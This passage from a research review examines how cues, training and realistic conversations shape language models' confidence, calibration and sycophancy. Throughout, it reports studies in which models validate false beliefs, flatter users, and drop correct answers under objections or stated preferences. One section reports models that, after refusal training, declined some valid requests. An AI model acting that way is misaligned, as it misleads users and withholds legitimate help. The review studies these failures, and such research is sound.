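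### From a cue to the confidence rating

These studies trace how cues affect the answer, usually through the scores for its option letter. None of them traces how cues affect the stored signal behind stated confidence. In their study of ratings, Kumaran and colleagues leave open whether an instruction to respond "confidently" would change that signal or only how the model reports it.

Their results still suggest how cues might work, though this is an inference. If a rating comes mainly from a summary the model forms at the answer, an earlier cue, such as a professor's opinion, could change the rating by changing the answer or by changing how favourably the model assesses the same answer. A remark placed after the answer can't do either, because later text cannot alter earlier activations, so any effect it has on the rating must occur at a later stage.

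Patching could test this. Researchers would keep the answer fixed and run the prompt with and without the professor's opinion. They would then copy the activations at the answer's last token and at the line break from the run with the opinion into the run without it. If the rating were 60% without the opinion, 75% with it and 70% after copying, about two-thirds of the opinion's effect would have passed through the summary.

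Raising a model's confidence may not protect it from misleading cues. Gupta and colleagues found that models were more likely to abandon answers they were less confident in (AUROC 0.69). But in 13 tests that used steering to change confidence, the change had no consistent effect on how often the models abandoned their answers.

Reducing attention to the cue worked better. In Gemma-2-2b, cutting it to a tenth removed 75% of the wrong answers that false suggestions had added, but also 76% of the accuracy that correct suggestions had added.

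## What training teaches models about confidence

The internal signals that connect a cue to an answer, and an answer to a confidence rating, come from training, which usually has three stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text, which produces a base model. Supervised fine-tuning continues this prediction on sample conversations. Preference training then makes the model more likely to write replies that people, or a model of their judgements, rate highly.

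Training could make a model too confident in general or too sensitive to particular cues. Most training studies measured only general overconfidence, so their bearing on cues often has to be inferred.

### Why predicting text can produce calibrated answers

Base models are often well calibrated, although nobody trains them to be. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They sample 50 answers to a question, group those that mean the same thing, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", and take the largest group's share of the samples as the model's confidence in that answer. A model is semantically calibrated if this confidence matches its accuracy, so that, for example, answers with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time.

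Pretraining minimises cross-entropy loss, which is lower when the model gives more probability to the text that actually follows. Suppose a model gives its favourite answer 70% on a set of two-way questions, but that answer follows only 60% of the time. Lowering the probability of every wording of the answer, until they total 60%, would reduce the loss:

before: −(0.6 × ln 0.7 + 0.4 × ln 0.3) = 0.696

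after: −(0.6 × ln 0.6 + 0.4 × ln 0.4) = 0.673

If this adjustment is easy to learn, the model should already have learned it during training. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense if and only if no such adjustment would lower its loss. They have only partial proofs about when an adjustment is easy to learn and whether models learn the easy ones during training.

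A model has to start adjusting at its first token, so it must be able to predict the distribution of its answers before it generates them, though it doesn't have to identify the right one. This is plausible for a question about the capital of France, but not for a mathematics problem that the model has to work through. The theory also requires cross-entropy training and questions similar to the training text, so it doesn't cover questions that test common misconceptions.

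The researchers ran more than 650 tests on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions. Nearly all the base models, whatever their size, were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. They became underconfident when they reasoned before answering mathematics problems. Their most common answer to a school problem was almost always right, even though it often made up only a modest share of the samples.

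To test the condition directly, the researchers also trained a small add-on for each of several Qwen2.5 models to predict the distribution of the model's final answers from the question alone. On school mathematics, calibration was better where the add-on predicted this distribution well.

The theory concerns how well a model's predictions match text, which can differ from how well they match the truth. In the earlier example, where replies often echo the user, training for lower loss would not correct the model's overconfidence in "Saturn", because the model already predicts the text as well as possible.

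Training only weakly favors correcting a model's response to rare cues. The adjustment above lowers the loss by 0.023 per question, but the same improvement for a cue that appears in one question out of 10,000 would lower the average loss by only about 0.000002. Base models may therefore be calibrated on ordinary questions and still misjudge unusual cues, though Nakkiran and colleagues didn't test this.

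### How preference training concentrates probability

The same researchers compared three versions of Mistral-7B. The base model and a version with supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated than one that had also gone through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. Since all three versions come from the same base model, this is good evidence that DPO made calibration worse.

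Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, attribute such damage to preference collapse. After training on a pair of replies, the model often favours the preferred one more strongly than people do:

P(preferred) / [P(preferred) + P(rejected)] > share of people who prefer it

If 70% of people prefer one reply to another, the model might favor it 95% to 5%. A plausible reason is that the training data often record only which reply won, not how many people disagreed. The loss therefore keeps falling as the gap between the replies widens. Xiao and colleagues argue that this overconfidence carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts most of its probability on one letter whether or not that letter is right.

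Two repairs were tested on four preference-trained models. The first, temperature scaling, spreads out the option probabilities by one fixed factor. The second fine-tunes the model on 3,000 questions paired with their correct answers.

| Model | ECE, original | ECE, temperature scaling | ECE, fine-tuned | Accuracy, original and fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (Tulu) | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 62%, 64% |
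| Vicuna 7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 43%, 45% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 62%, 66% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 63%, 65% |

The Llama model's mean confidence fell from about 82% to at most 66%, by the earlier estimate (accuracy plus ECE). Fine-tuning still helped all four models on science questions from a dataset not used in training, but temperature scaling did slightly better for two of them.

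The success of fine-tuning doesn't prove that preference collapse caused the overconfidence. Xiao and colleagues also chose these models for their poor calibration, and left out the official Llama 3.1 8B because its calibration was decent. Preference training can therefore harm calibration, but doesn't always do so. Collapse is a plausible mechanism, but their experiments didn't isolate it.

If collapse scales up all of a model's log-odds, it would also magnify the effect of cues. If training doubled every log-odds, for example, a user's remark that used to raise confidence from 50% to 60% would now raise it to 69%. The model would treat a user who is right 60% of the time like one who is right 69% of the time, without having learned anything about users. Comparing the effect of the same remark before and after preference training would test this.

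### Reward models that prefer confident answers

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) can also raise the confidence a model states. In RLHF, a reward model learns from people's choices to score replies, and the language model learns to write replies that score well. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) added random confidence scores to existing replies. When two replies were identical except that one stated a confidence of 7 to 10 and the other 0 to 3, the reward models consistently scored the more confident one higher, whether the reply itself was good or bad.

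To see whether language models learn this preference, Leng and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B in several ways with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. These are the model's results on everyday reasoning questions that it answered directly. Mean confidence is again estimated as accuracy plus ECE.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | Mean stated confidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 72% | 0.208 | 93% | 0.59 |
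| Ordinary PPO | 76% | 0.173 | 94% | 0.58 |
| PPO with requests for confidence | 77% | 0.222 | 100% | 0.51 |
| The same, with a corrected reward model | 77% | 0.121 | 89% | 0.56 |
| PPO with a corrected reward calculation | 77% | 0.046 | 82% | 0.58 |

The corrected reward model had learned to score good replies higher when they came with high confidence, and bad replies higher when they came with low confidence. Replacing the ordinary reward model with this one lowered mean confidence from almost 100% to 89%, while accuracy hardly changed. This is strong evidence that a language model can become overconfident because its reward model scores confident replies higher.

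Ordinary PPO had a much smaller effect, presumably because its training prompts never asked for a confidence score. Across six datasets, with and without written reasoning, it lowered Llama's ECE in 9 of 12 comparisons. But accuracy usually rose, and mean confidence, estimated the same way, rose in all 12 by an average of about 1 percentage point. Llama already stated very high confidence before PPO, so reward bias can't explain all of its overconfidence.

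The corrected calculation leaves the reward model alone. It removes the confidence score from a reply, scores the rest, and compares the result r with a running average of recent scores:

new reward = r + 2 × (r − average) × (confidence − 0.5)

Stating 90% confidence adds 0.8 to the reward of a reply that scores 1 point above average and subtracts 0.8 from one that scores 1 point below. The method needs no answer key, but a fluent wrong answer can still score above average and have its high confidence rewarded. Both corrections improved the scale of the ratings, but neither raised AUROC above its level before PPO on these questions, so the ratings were no better than before PPO at separating right answers from wrong ones.

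This kind of bias explains high ratings better than it explains sensitivity to cues. If training pushes all ratings toward the top of the scale, there is less room for a professor's opinion to raise them.

### Tracing stated confidence to training text

A model may also learn how confident answers sound without learning when confidence is justified. Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, looked for evidence of this in models whose training data are public. For each question, they retrieved ten training documents that share words with the question and answer, and ten that share words with the request for a confidence score and the model's response to it. They then estimated each document's influence on the stated confidence. The estimate is high if training on the document would change the model's numerical representations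 of words in nearly the same direction as training on the confidence response.

Comparing each document in one set with each in the other gives 100 comparisons per question. The main result is the number that the content documents won divided by the number they lost:

| Model | Ratio | Share won by content documents |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-13B | 0.78 | 44% |
| OLMo-7B | 1.16 | 54% |
| OLMo2-7B | 1.42 | 59% |

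Xia and colleagues conclude that models may learn to sound confident without understanding when confidence is warranted. *Identifying Influences on Language Model Trustworthiness* (Xia, 2026), a University of Vienna thesis that includes this work, likewise concludes that stated confidence may come more from linguistic patterns than from relevant content. The figures give this only limited support, because documents about confidence had the advantage in only one of the three models, and the advantage was small.

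The measure also barely changed when the researchers left out the number the model stated; for OLMo2-13B, for example, the ratio went from 0.78 to 0.75. They take this as a sign of robustness, but it also suggests that the measure does little to explain why a model stated 90% rather than 40%. Matching by shared words misses relevant documents that use other words, and influence scores of this kind sometimes poorly predict the effects of retraining. Removing documents about confidence and retraining the model would be a more direct but expensive test.

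### Training for warmth

The clearest evidence that training can change how a model responds to a cue comes from work on tone. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) retrained five language models to write warmer replies and compared each with its original version. Error rates on consequential tasks rose by 10 to 30 percentage points. The increase was largest when users expressed vulnerability, which has no bearing on whether a factual claim is true.

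In an announcement of the study, Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) add that warmer models were 40% more likely to validate users' false beliefs. This is a relative increase, so if an original model validated 20% of such beliefs, its warm version would validate 28%.

Because each warm model has an original counterpart, the comparison shows that the retraining caused the change. It is less certain why a friendlier tone would increase agreement. One possibility is that warm replies in human writing often comfort or agree with the other person, so a model that learns the tone also learns to agree. The figures count errors and agreement, so they don't measure how much the models' confidence changed. A model may agree with a belief while still giving it a low probability.

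### Training on a Bayesian reasoner's guesses

Training can also teach models to update on evidence. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) had a model recommend one of three flights, then told it which one the user chose. Over five rounds, the model had to work out how much the user cared about price, duration, stops and departure time. A program that applies Bayes' rule exactly to 624 possible sets of preferences gives the best achievable performance.

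The researchers trained one version of each model on the flights that users actually preferred and another on the program's best guesses. The cells give accuracy on new flights after one round, then after five:

| Model | Original | Trained on correct answers | Trained on Bayesian guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37%, 37% | 50%, 61% | 57%, 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36%, 38% | 48%, 62% | 57%, 75% |
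| Qwen2.5-7B | 37%, 37% | 43%, 53% | 55%, 68% |

The program itself scored 58% and 81%, and guessing gives 33%. The original models learned almost nothing from the user's choices.

Although many of the program's guesses are wrong, they teach the model better than correct answers do, probably because they depend only on evidence the model can see. The correct answer in an early round depends on preferences the user hasn't yet revealed, so the model can't derive it from the conversation.

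*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) examined the Gemma versions more closely. The version trained on the Bayesian program's guesses matched the program's recommendation 84% of the time, against 69% for the version trained on correct answers. Changing the order of the evidence made no significant difference, as Bayes' rule requires. The researchers could also read estimates of the user's preferences from the model's activations, from layers 15 to 25 onward. These estimates were closer to the program's own estimates in the version trained on its guesses.

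That version's probabilities were still more concentrated than the program's, which makes sense because the training text contained only the program's top choice. If the program recommends a flight that has a 60% chance of being right, a model that predicts the recommendation perfectly gives that flight 100%. Training on the program's probabilities would give the model a better target for its confidence.

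### Rewarding accurate confidence

Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, rewarded a model directly for stating accurate confidence. If it states a probability p that its answer is right, the rewards are

right answer: 2p − p²

wrong answer: −p²

If a model states confidence p and is right with probability q, its expected reward is 2qp − p². This is highest when p equals q, so overstating or understating its confidence lowers the expected reward.

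On factual questions, expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.383 to 0.049 and the Brier score fell from 0.504 to 0.166, while accuracy stayed near 35%. Stating 36% for every answer would have given a Brier score of about 0.230, so the training did more than lower the ratings. The trained model's ratings also separated many of its right answers from its wrong ones. The share of errors made with confidence above 0.7, which the paper counts as strongly overconfident, fell from 88.6% to 3.9%.

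A second version trained the model to write a marker whenever its reasoning seemed unreliable. A right answer scored 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, while a wrong answer scored −2 without it and 0 with it, so using the marker raises the expected score when the chance of being right is below 57%. The share of wrong answers that came with a marker rose from 38% to 59% across six datasets.

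Accuracy also rose, from 18% to 29%, but this may be mostly because more replies ended with the required answer line. Only 59% did before training, and nearly all did afterwards. Among replies with that line, accuracy was roughly 30% before training and 29% after.

### Cues absent from training

Some of these gains carry over to new tasks. A version of Gemma trained on Bayesian guesses about flights scored 66% on hotel recommendations without further training, compared with 37% for the original model. On a shopping task with real products, it scored 73%, compared with 54% for the original. It also learned from the choices of real people.

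But all these tasks require inferring people's preferences from their choices, and users know their own preferences far better than they know facts about planets. A model that has learned to follow a user's choices closely might even give too much weight to the user's opinion about a fact, and the transfer tests would not reveal this.

Rewards for accurate confidence have a similar limit. If the training prompts never include professors' opinions, a model loses no reward for becoming 15 percentage points more confident in an answer when a professor endorses it. If they do include them, the model learns how reliable those opinions are in the training data, which may differ from how reliable they are in later users' prompts.

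Training aimed at a single problem has produced mixed results. BayesSFT reduced the user's extra influence on the model but made the model more responsive to third parties. Training models to resist repeated tables also worked on new kinds of source, though the cue was still repetition. NOVA and CalibraRL trained on questions with retrieved passages and improved calibration on the same kind of question.

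Researchers could run a stronger test by training a model on prompts with some kinds of cue, such as job titles and repeated claims, and testing it on others, such as praise and irrelevant text. They would also need to test it on a kind of evidence absent from training, such as a table of measurements. If the trained model responded less than before to the new cues but just as much to the new evidence, it would have learned something general about what justifies confidence. If it responded less to both, it would only have learned to give the prompt less weight.

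## Observations from realistic use

Most of the experiments so far changed one part of a short prompt. In ordinary use, a prompt may combine weeks of earlier conversation, a profile of the user, retrieved documents and several objections. Studies of such situations usually count how often a model agrees or changes its answer, but rarely measure its confidence.

### Weeks of earlier conversation

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of real chat histories. For two weeks, 38 students used a chatbot for their everyday questions, making 90 queries each on average. The researchers then placed each student's history, typically about 34,000 tokens long, before ten new requests for personal advice. They adapted these requests from Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. A response counted as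 sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong, so the study measures agreement rather than confidence.

The last three columns show the change in percentage points for each kind of added context:

| Model | Sycophantic with no context | Unrelated conversations | User's own conversations | Profile of the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 73% | +5 | +4 | +16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +9 | +12 | +45 |
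| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +15 | +25 | not significant |

The unrelated conversations came from a public dataset and contained nothing about the user. For GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini, these conversations had nearly the same effect as the user's own history, so most of the history's effect may come from any long text in the prompt. Llama's figures are less reliable because the researchers had to exclude many contexts that made it write nonsense.

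Claude Sonnet 4's rate rose by 33 points with a profile of the user but only 2 with the full conversations, while GPT-5.1's didn't change significantly with either. But the prompt that supplied the profile also told the model to personalise its response. Giving a model the same instruction with a stranger's profile would show whether the instruction or the information about the user caused the increase.

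Information about the user did sometimes matter in a second test, in which participants rated how closely explanations of political topics matched their own views. Adding their history made no significant difference on average, but the explanations matched more closely when the model could infer their politics accurately.

### Repeated objections in medical conversations

In *The Doctor Will Agree With You Now* (2026), Kim, Luo and colleagues tested ten models with benchmark questions and a simulated user. The questions were 897 clinical cases that needed a diagnosis and 1,000 research questions with the answers yes, no or maybe. After each answer, another model objected four times. It first expressed mild confusion, then restated a misconception, gave a personal anecdote and finally questioned the AI's credibility. The table shows the share of cases in which a model had kept its original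 answer throughout:

| Model | Diagnosis, after one objection | Diagnosis, after four | Research question, after one | Research question, after four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97% | 81% | 90% | 50% |
| GPT-5 | 93% | 83% | 62% | 17% |
| GPT-4.1 | 84% | 49% | 55% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 16% | 53% | 16% |

On the research questions, GPT-5 abandoned 88% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones. Kim and colleagues suggest that models are more confident when defending wrong answers, but they didn't measure confidence. They also note that OpenAI's models tended to choose "maybe" and stick to it. If "maybe" was wrong more often than "yes" or "no", that tendency alone could produce the difference.

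Each kind of objection always came at the same turn. Gemini 3 Pro changed its diagnosis most often after the anecdote, but this could be because it was an anecdote or because it came third. *MedPRESS* (2026), a benchmark with five-turn conversations, has the same limitation, since its simulated patients change their argument and become more forceful at the same time. Four orders would be enough to place each of the four objections once at every turn.

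Two other simulations suggest that the kind of argument matters less than whether someone objects. In *SycoEval-EM* (2026), simulated emergency patients pressed 20 models for scans and drugs. Each persuasion tactic succeeded 30% to 36% of the time, although models gave in to requests for scans more often than for opioids (39% against 25%). In *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026), simulated patients disputed a diagnosis for three turns. In every model but one, at least 70% of the changes in leading diagnosis came after the first objection, which contained no new clinical information. The exception was Gemma 3 27B, which had changed its leading diagnosis in 38% of conversations after one objection and 71% after three.

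Offering alternatives one at a time can reduce accuracy even if the user doesn't argue for them. *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) turned medical exam questions into scripted conversations. A model first chose between the right answer and a wrong one, then decided whether to switch as each remaining wrong option appeared. On MedMCQA, 17 models averaged 59% accuracy when they saw all the options together and 42% when they saw them in sequence.

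That average exaggerates how easily most models give in. Three Qwen3 models finished at about 13%, close to the 12.5% expected from a coin toss at each of the three turns, so they probably weren't evaluating the suggestions. Without these three models, the average drop is about 10 points instead of 17. GPT-5.2 lost only 2.5 points.

Guo and colleagues also measured how much the content of a suggestion matters. They used published clinical cases in which a model had correctly answered "none of the above", then offered it another option. GPT-5.2 accepted 93% of right options and 20% of wrong ones. GPT-4o accepted 94% and 53%, so it was influenced much more by simply being offered an option. The researchers recommend tracking token probabilities across turns to show how far a model's confidence moves before it switches answers.

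Models can also respond sensibly to several opinions. *ROUNDS* (2026) gave models written opinions from panels of five clinicians. Accuracy rose as more of the panel supported the right diagnosis, even when the majority opinion stayed the same. This is reasonable if the clinicians judge independently. But models also abandoned correct diagnoses without new clinical evidence, and they gave wrong answers more often than they declined to answer.

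### Agreeing without believing

A model can go along with a claim it knows enough to reject. *When helpfulness backfires* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested models with single benchmark requests that treated two names for the same drug as different drugs. One example is a request to explain why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol, a brand of acetaminophen. GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini complied with all 50 requests, and Llama 3 8B complied with 47. Earlier tests had shown that these models could match the names almost perfectly.

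The study measures compliance, so it doesn't show that the requests changed the probability the models assigned to the claim. When the prompt allowed refusal and reminded the models to recall the facts, GPT-4 and GPT-4o rejected 47 of the 50 requests and explained that the names meant the same drug, which suggests that the knowledge was still available.

Training GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 8B on 300 such requests paired with clear refusals also helped. On cancer drugs absent from training, refusals rose from 12% to 100% for GPT-4o mini and from 30% to 99% for Llama 3 8B. But after training, GPT-4o mini complied with only 15 of 20 valid requests and Llama 3 8B with only 12, so they may have become too ready to refuse.

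### Financial agents

Zhao, Balagopalan and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Agreement*, tested eight models on two financial benchmarks. The questions have reference answers, and the second benchmark requires models to find evidence in company filings with search and other tools. The researchers had a simulated user object and propose a wrong answer, or supplied invented personal beliefs and preferences that favoured one. The preferences appeared either in the user's prompt or as the result of a tool call. These are four models' accuracies on the first benchmark, FinanceBench:

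| Model | No addition | Neutral text | Objection with a wrong answer | Preferences in the prompt | Preferences from a tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 87% | 83% | 87% | 49% | 79% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89% | 83% | 69% | 55% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83% | 83% | 71% | 24% | 39% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 79% | 85% | 76% | 27% | 35% |

Preferences reduced accuracy far more than objections did. Neutral text had little effect, so prompt length doesn't explain the difference. Timing might explain part of it. The preferences were present from the start, while the objections came after the model had answered, and models tend to keep an answer that is already in their context.

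On the second benchmark, preferences in the prompt reduced Kimi's accuracy from 50% to 12% but left Opus's almost unchanged, at 66% compared with 65%.

A user's preferences are not evidence about a figure in a company's accounts. But a model may change its answer to suit the user without becoming less sure of the figure, and these tests can't distinguish that from a loss of confidence. The eight models acknowledged the influence of preferences in the prompt in only 23% to 49% of their FinanceBench responses. When another model first removed the preferences, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 49% to 67% and Gemini's from 24% to 61%, but both remained well below their original levels.

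### How a rational user becomes too certain

A model that adapts to the user's view can also change the user's confidence. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, show that this can happen even to someone who applies Bayes' rule correctly. Their model has four steps:

1. A user sees some initial data d₀ and gives each hypothesis h a probability p(h | d₀).
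2. The user picks a hypothesis h* according to those probabilities and tells the chatbot.
3. The chatbot replies with an example d₁. An unbiased chatbot would draw it from the real world, but a sycophantic one draws it from the examples expected if h* were true, p(d | h*).
4. The user, who assumes the example is unbiased, multiplies p(h | d₀) by p(d₁ | h) and rescales.

Suppose a user is 60% confident in hypothesis A and 40% confident in hypothesis B, and B is true. Examples favour A with probability 0.8 if A is true and 0.2 if B is true. An example that favours A raises the user's confidence in A to 86%, and one that favours B lowers it to 27%. With an unbiased chatbot, 20% of users see an example favouring A, so average confidence in A falls from 60% to 39%.

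With a sycophantic chatbot, the 60% of users who name A see an example favouring A with probability 0.8, and the 40% who name B see one with probability 0.2. Overall, 56% of users see an example favouring A. Average confidence in A is then 0.56 × 0.857 + 0.44 × 0.273 = 0.60, exactly where it started. Batista and Griffiths prove that this holds for any set of hypotheses:

average p(h | d₀, d₁) = Σ_d [ p(d | h) p(h | d₀) / p(d | d₀) ] × p(d | d₀) = p(h | d₀)

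Here p(d | d₀) is the probability the user assigns to example d, averaged over all hypotheses. The sycophantic chatbot produces examples with the same frequencies, because users name each hypothesis in proportion to how strongly they believe it. The two terms therefore cancel, and the group learns nothing.

Individual users still become more certain. A user who names A and sees three examples in a row that favour it becomes 99% confident in A (odds of 96 to 1), although A is false. The chance of this is 51% if the chatbot keeps choosing examples to fit A, but less than 1% if the examples are unbiased.

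The user's mistake is the assumption in the last step. If they knew that the chatbot would choose examples to fit A whether or not A was true, they would give the examples a likelihood ratio of 1 and stay at 60%.

### The number game

Batista and Griffiths tested the prediction with 557 people, who had to guess the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but many people first guess something narrower, such as "increases by two". GPT-5.1 supplied two more sequences. In each of the three rounds, participants stated a rule and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100, so the study measures people's stated confidence rather than the model's.

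| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Mean change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No special instruction | 5.9% | +5.4 |

Every sequence chosen to fit a guess also satisfied the true rule, so the chatbot could mislead people without giving a false example. A version told to be enthusiastic and validating, but not told how to choose sequences, had a discovery rate of 11.8%. Praise therefore doesn't seem necessary for the effect.

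The rise in confidence supports the theory well, but it is less clear that GPT-5.1's ordinary behaviour was sycophantic. A sequence such as 8-10-12 is an obvious continuation of 2-4-6, so the model might have offered it without knowing the participant's guess. Hiding the guess from the model would test this. The researchers also call the last two conditions in the table statistically equivalent, but their test allowed the discovery rates to differ by up to 11.9 percentage points, which is more than either rate.

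United Nations University's *The echo chamber in your pocket* describes another model of an ideal Bayesian user, in which the chatbot's approval of an idea leads the user to propose a bolder version. The chatbot approves that too, and the user's confidence keeps growing.

### Certainty about politics and personal disputes

Similar effects appear in conversations about politics. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people, four language models and four political topics. Brief conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people's views more extreme and more certain, while chatbots that challenged them had the opposite effect. The sycophantic chatbots also increased people's belief that they were better than average in qualities such as intelligence and empathy.

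A one-sided choice of facts caused the increase in certainty, while validation mainly made the conversations more enjoyable. People also considered the sycophantic chatbots unbiased. Both findings fit Batista and Griffiths's model, in which users treat selected evidence as a fair sample. But political questions often have no agreed answer, so greater certainty about them isn't necessarily an error.

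The pattern is similar in personal disputes. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In experiments with 2,405 participants, a single sycophantic conversation made people surer that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship.

A user who becomes more certain may write more forcefully. In BASIL, more forceful wording increased one model's shift toward the user's opinion. To show how much the user's confidence and the model's affect each other, a study would have to record both after every turn.

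### Developers' reports

AI companies can observe sycophancy in real conversations. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a sycophantic update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the update validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) used an automated classifier to examine about 38,000 real conversations in which people asked for advice about their own lives. The classifier found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of them overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The rate was 18% when users pushed back and 9% when they didn't. These figures describe Claude's wording and behaviour but not its confidence.

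Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without, but pushback may not explain all of the difference. Users pushed back more often in conversations about relationships (21%, compared with 15% on average in other areas), so the topic may explain part of it. Users who push back may also supply more one-sided detail. And one of the classifier's criteria was whether Claude maintained its position when challenged, which Claude could fail to do only in conversations where the user challenged it.

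Anthropic used these patterns to create training conversations about relationships. Claude Opus 4.7 then had half the sycophancy rate of Opus 4.6 on that topic, but the company notes that it can't attribute the drop to the new training data because too much else changed between the models.

Records of real use can't establish which part of a conversation caused a shift in the model's response, however many conversations they include. Researchers could identify the cause by replaying those conversations with parts removed. Anthropic already gives new models part of an old conversation and grades their next response. Researchers could instead keep the model the same, stop the conversation just after an objection, and compare its next response with and without that objection. They could then repeat the test without the user's profile, and again without either the profile or the objection, to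 see whether the two cues reinforce each other. Recording the probability the model assigns to a fixed claim each time would also show whether its confidence changed or only its willingness to disagree.
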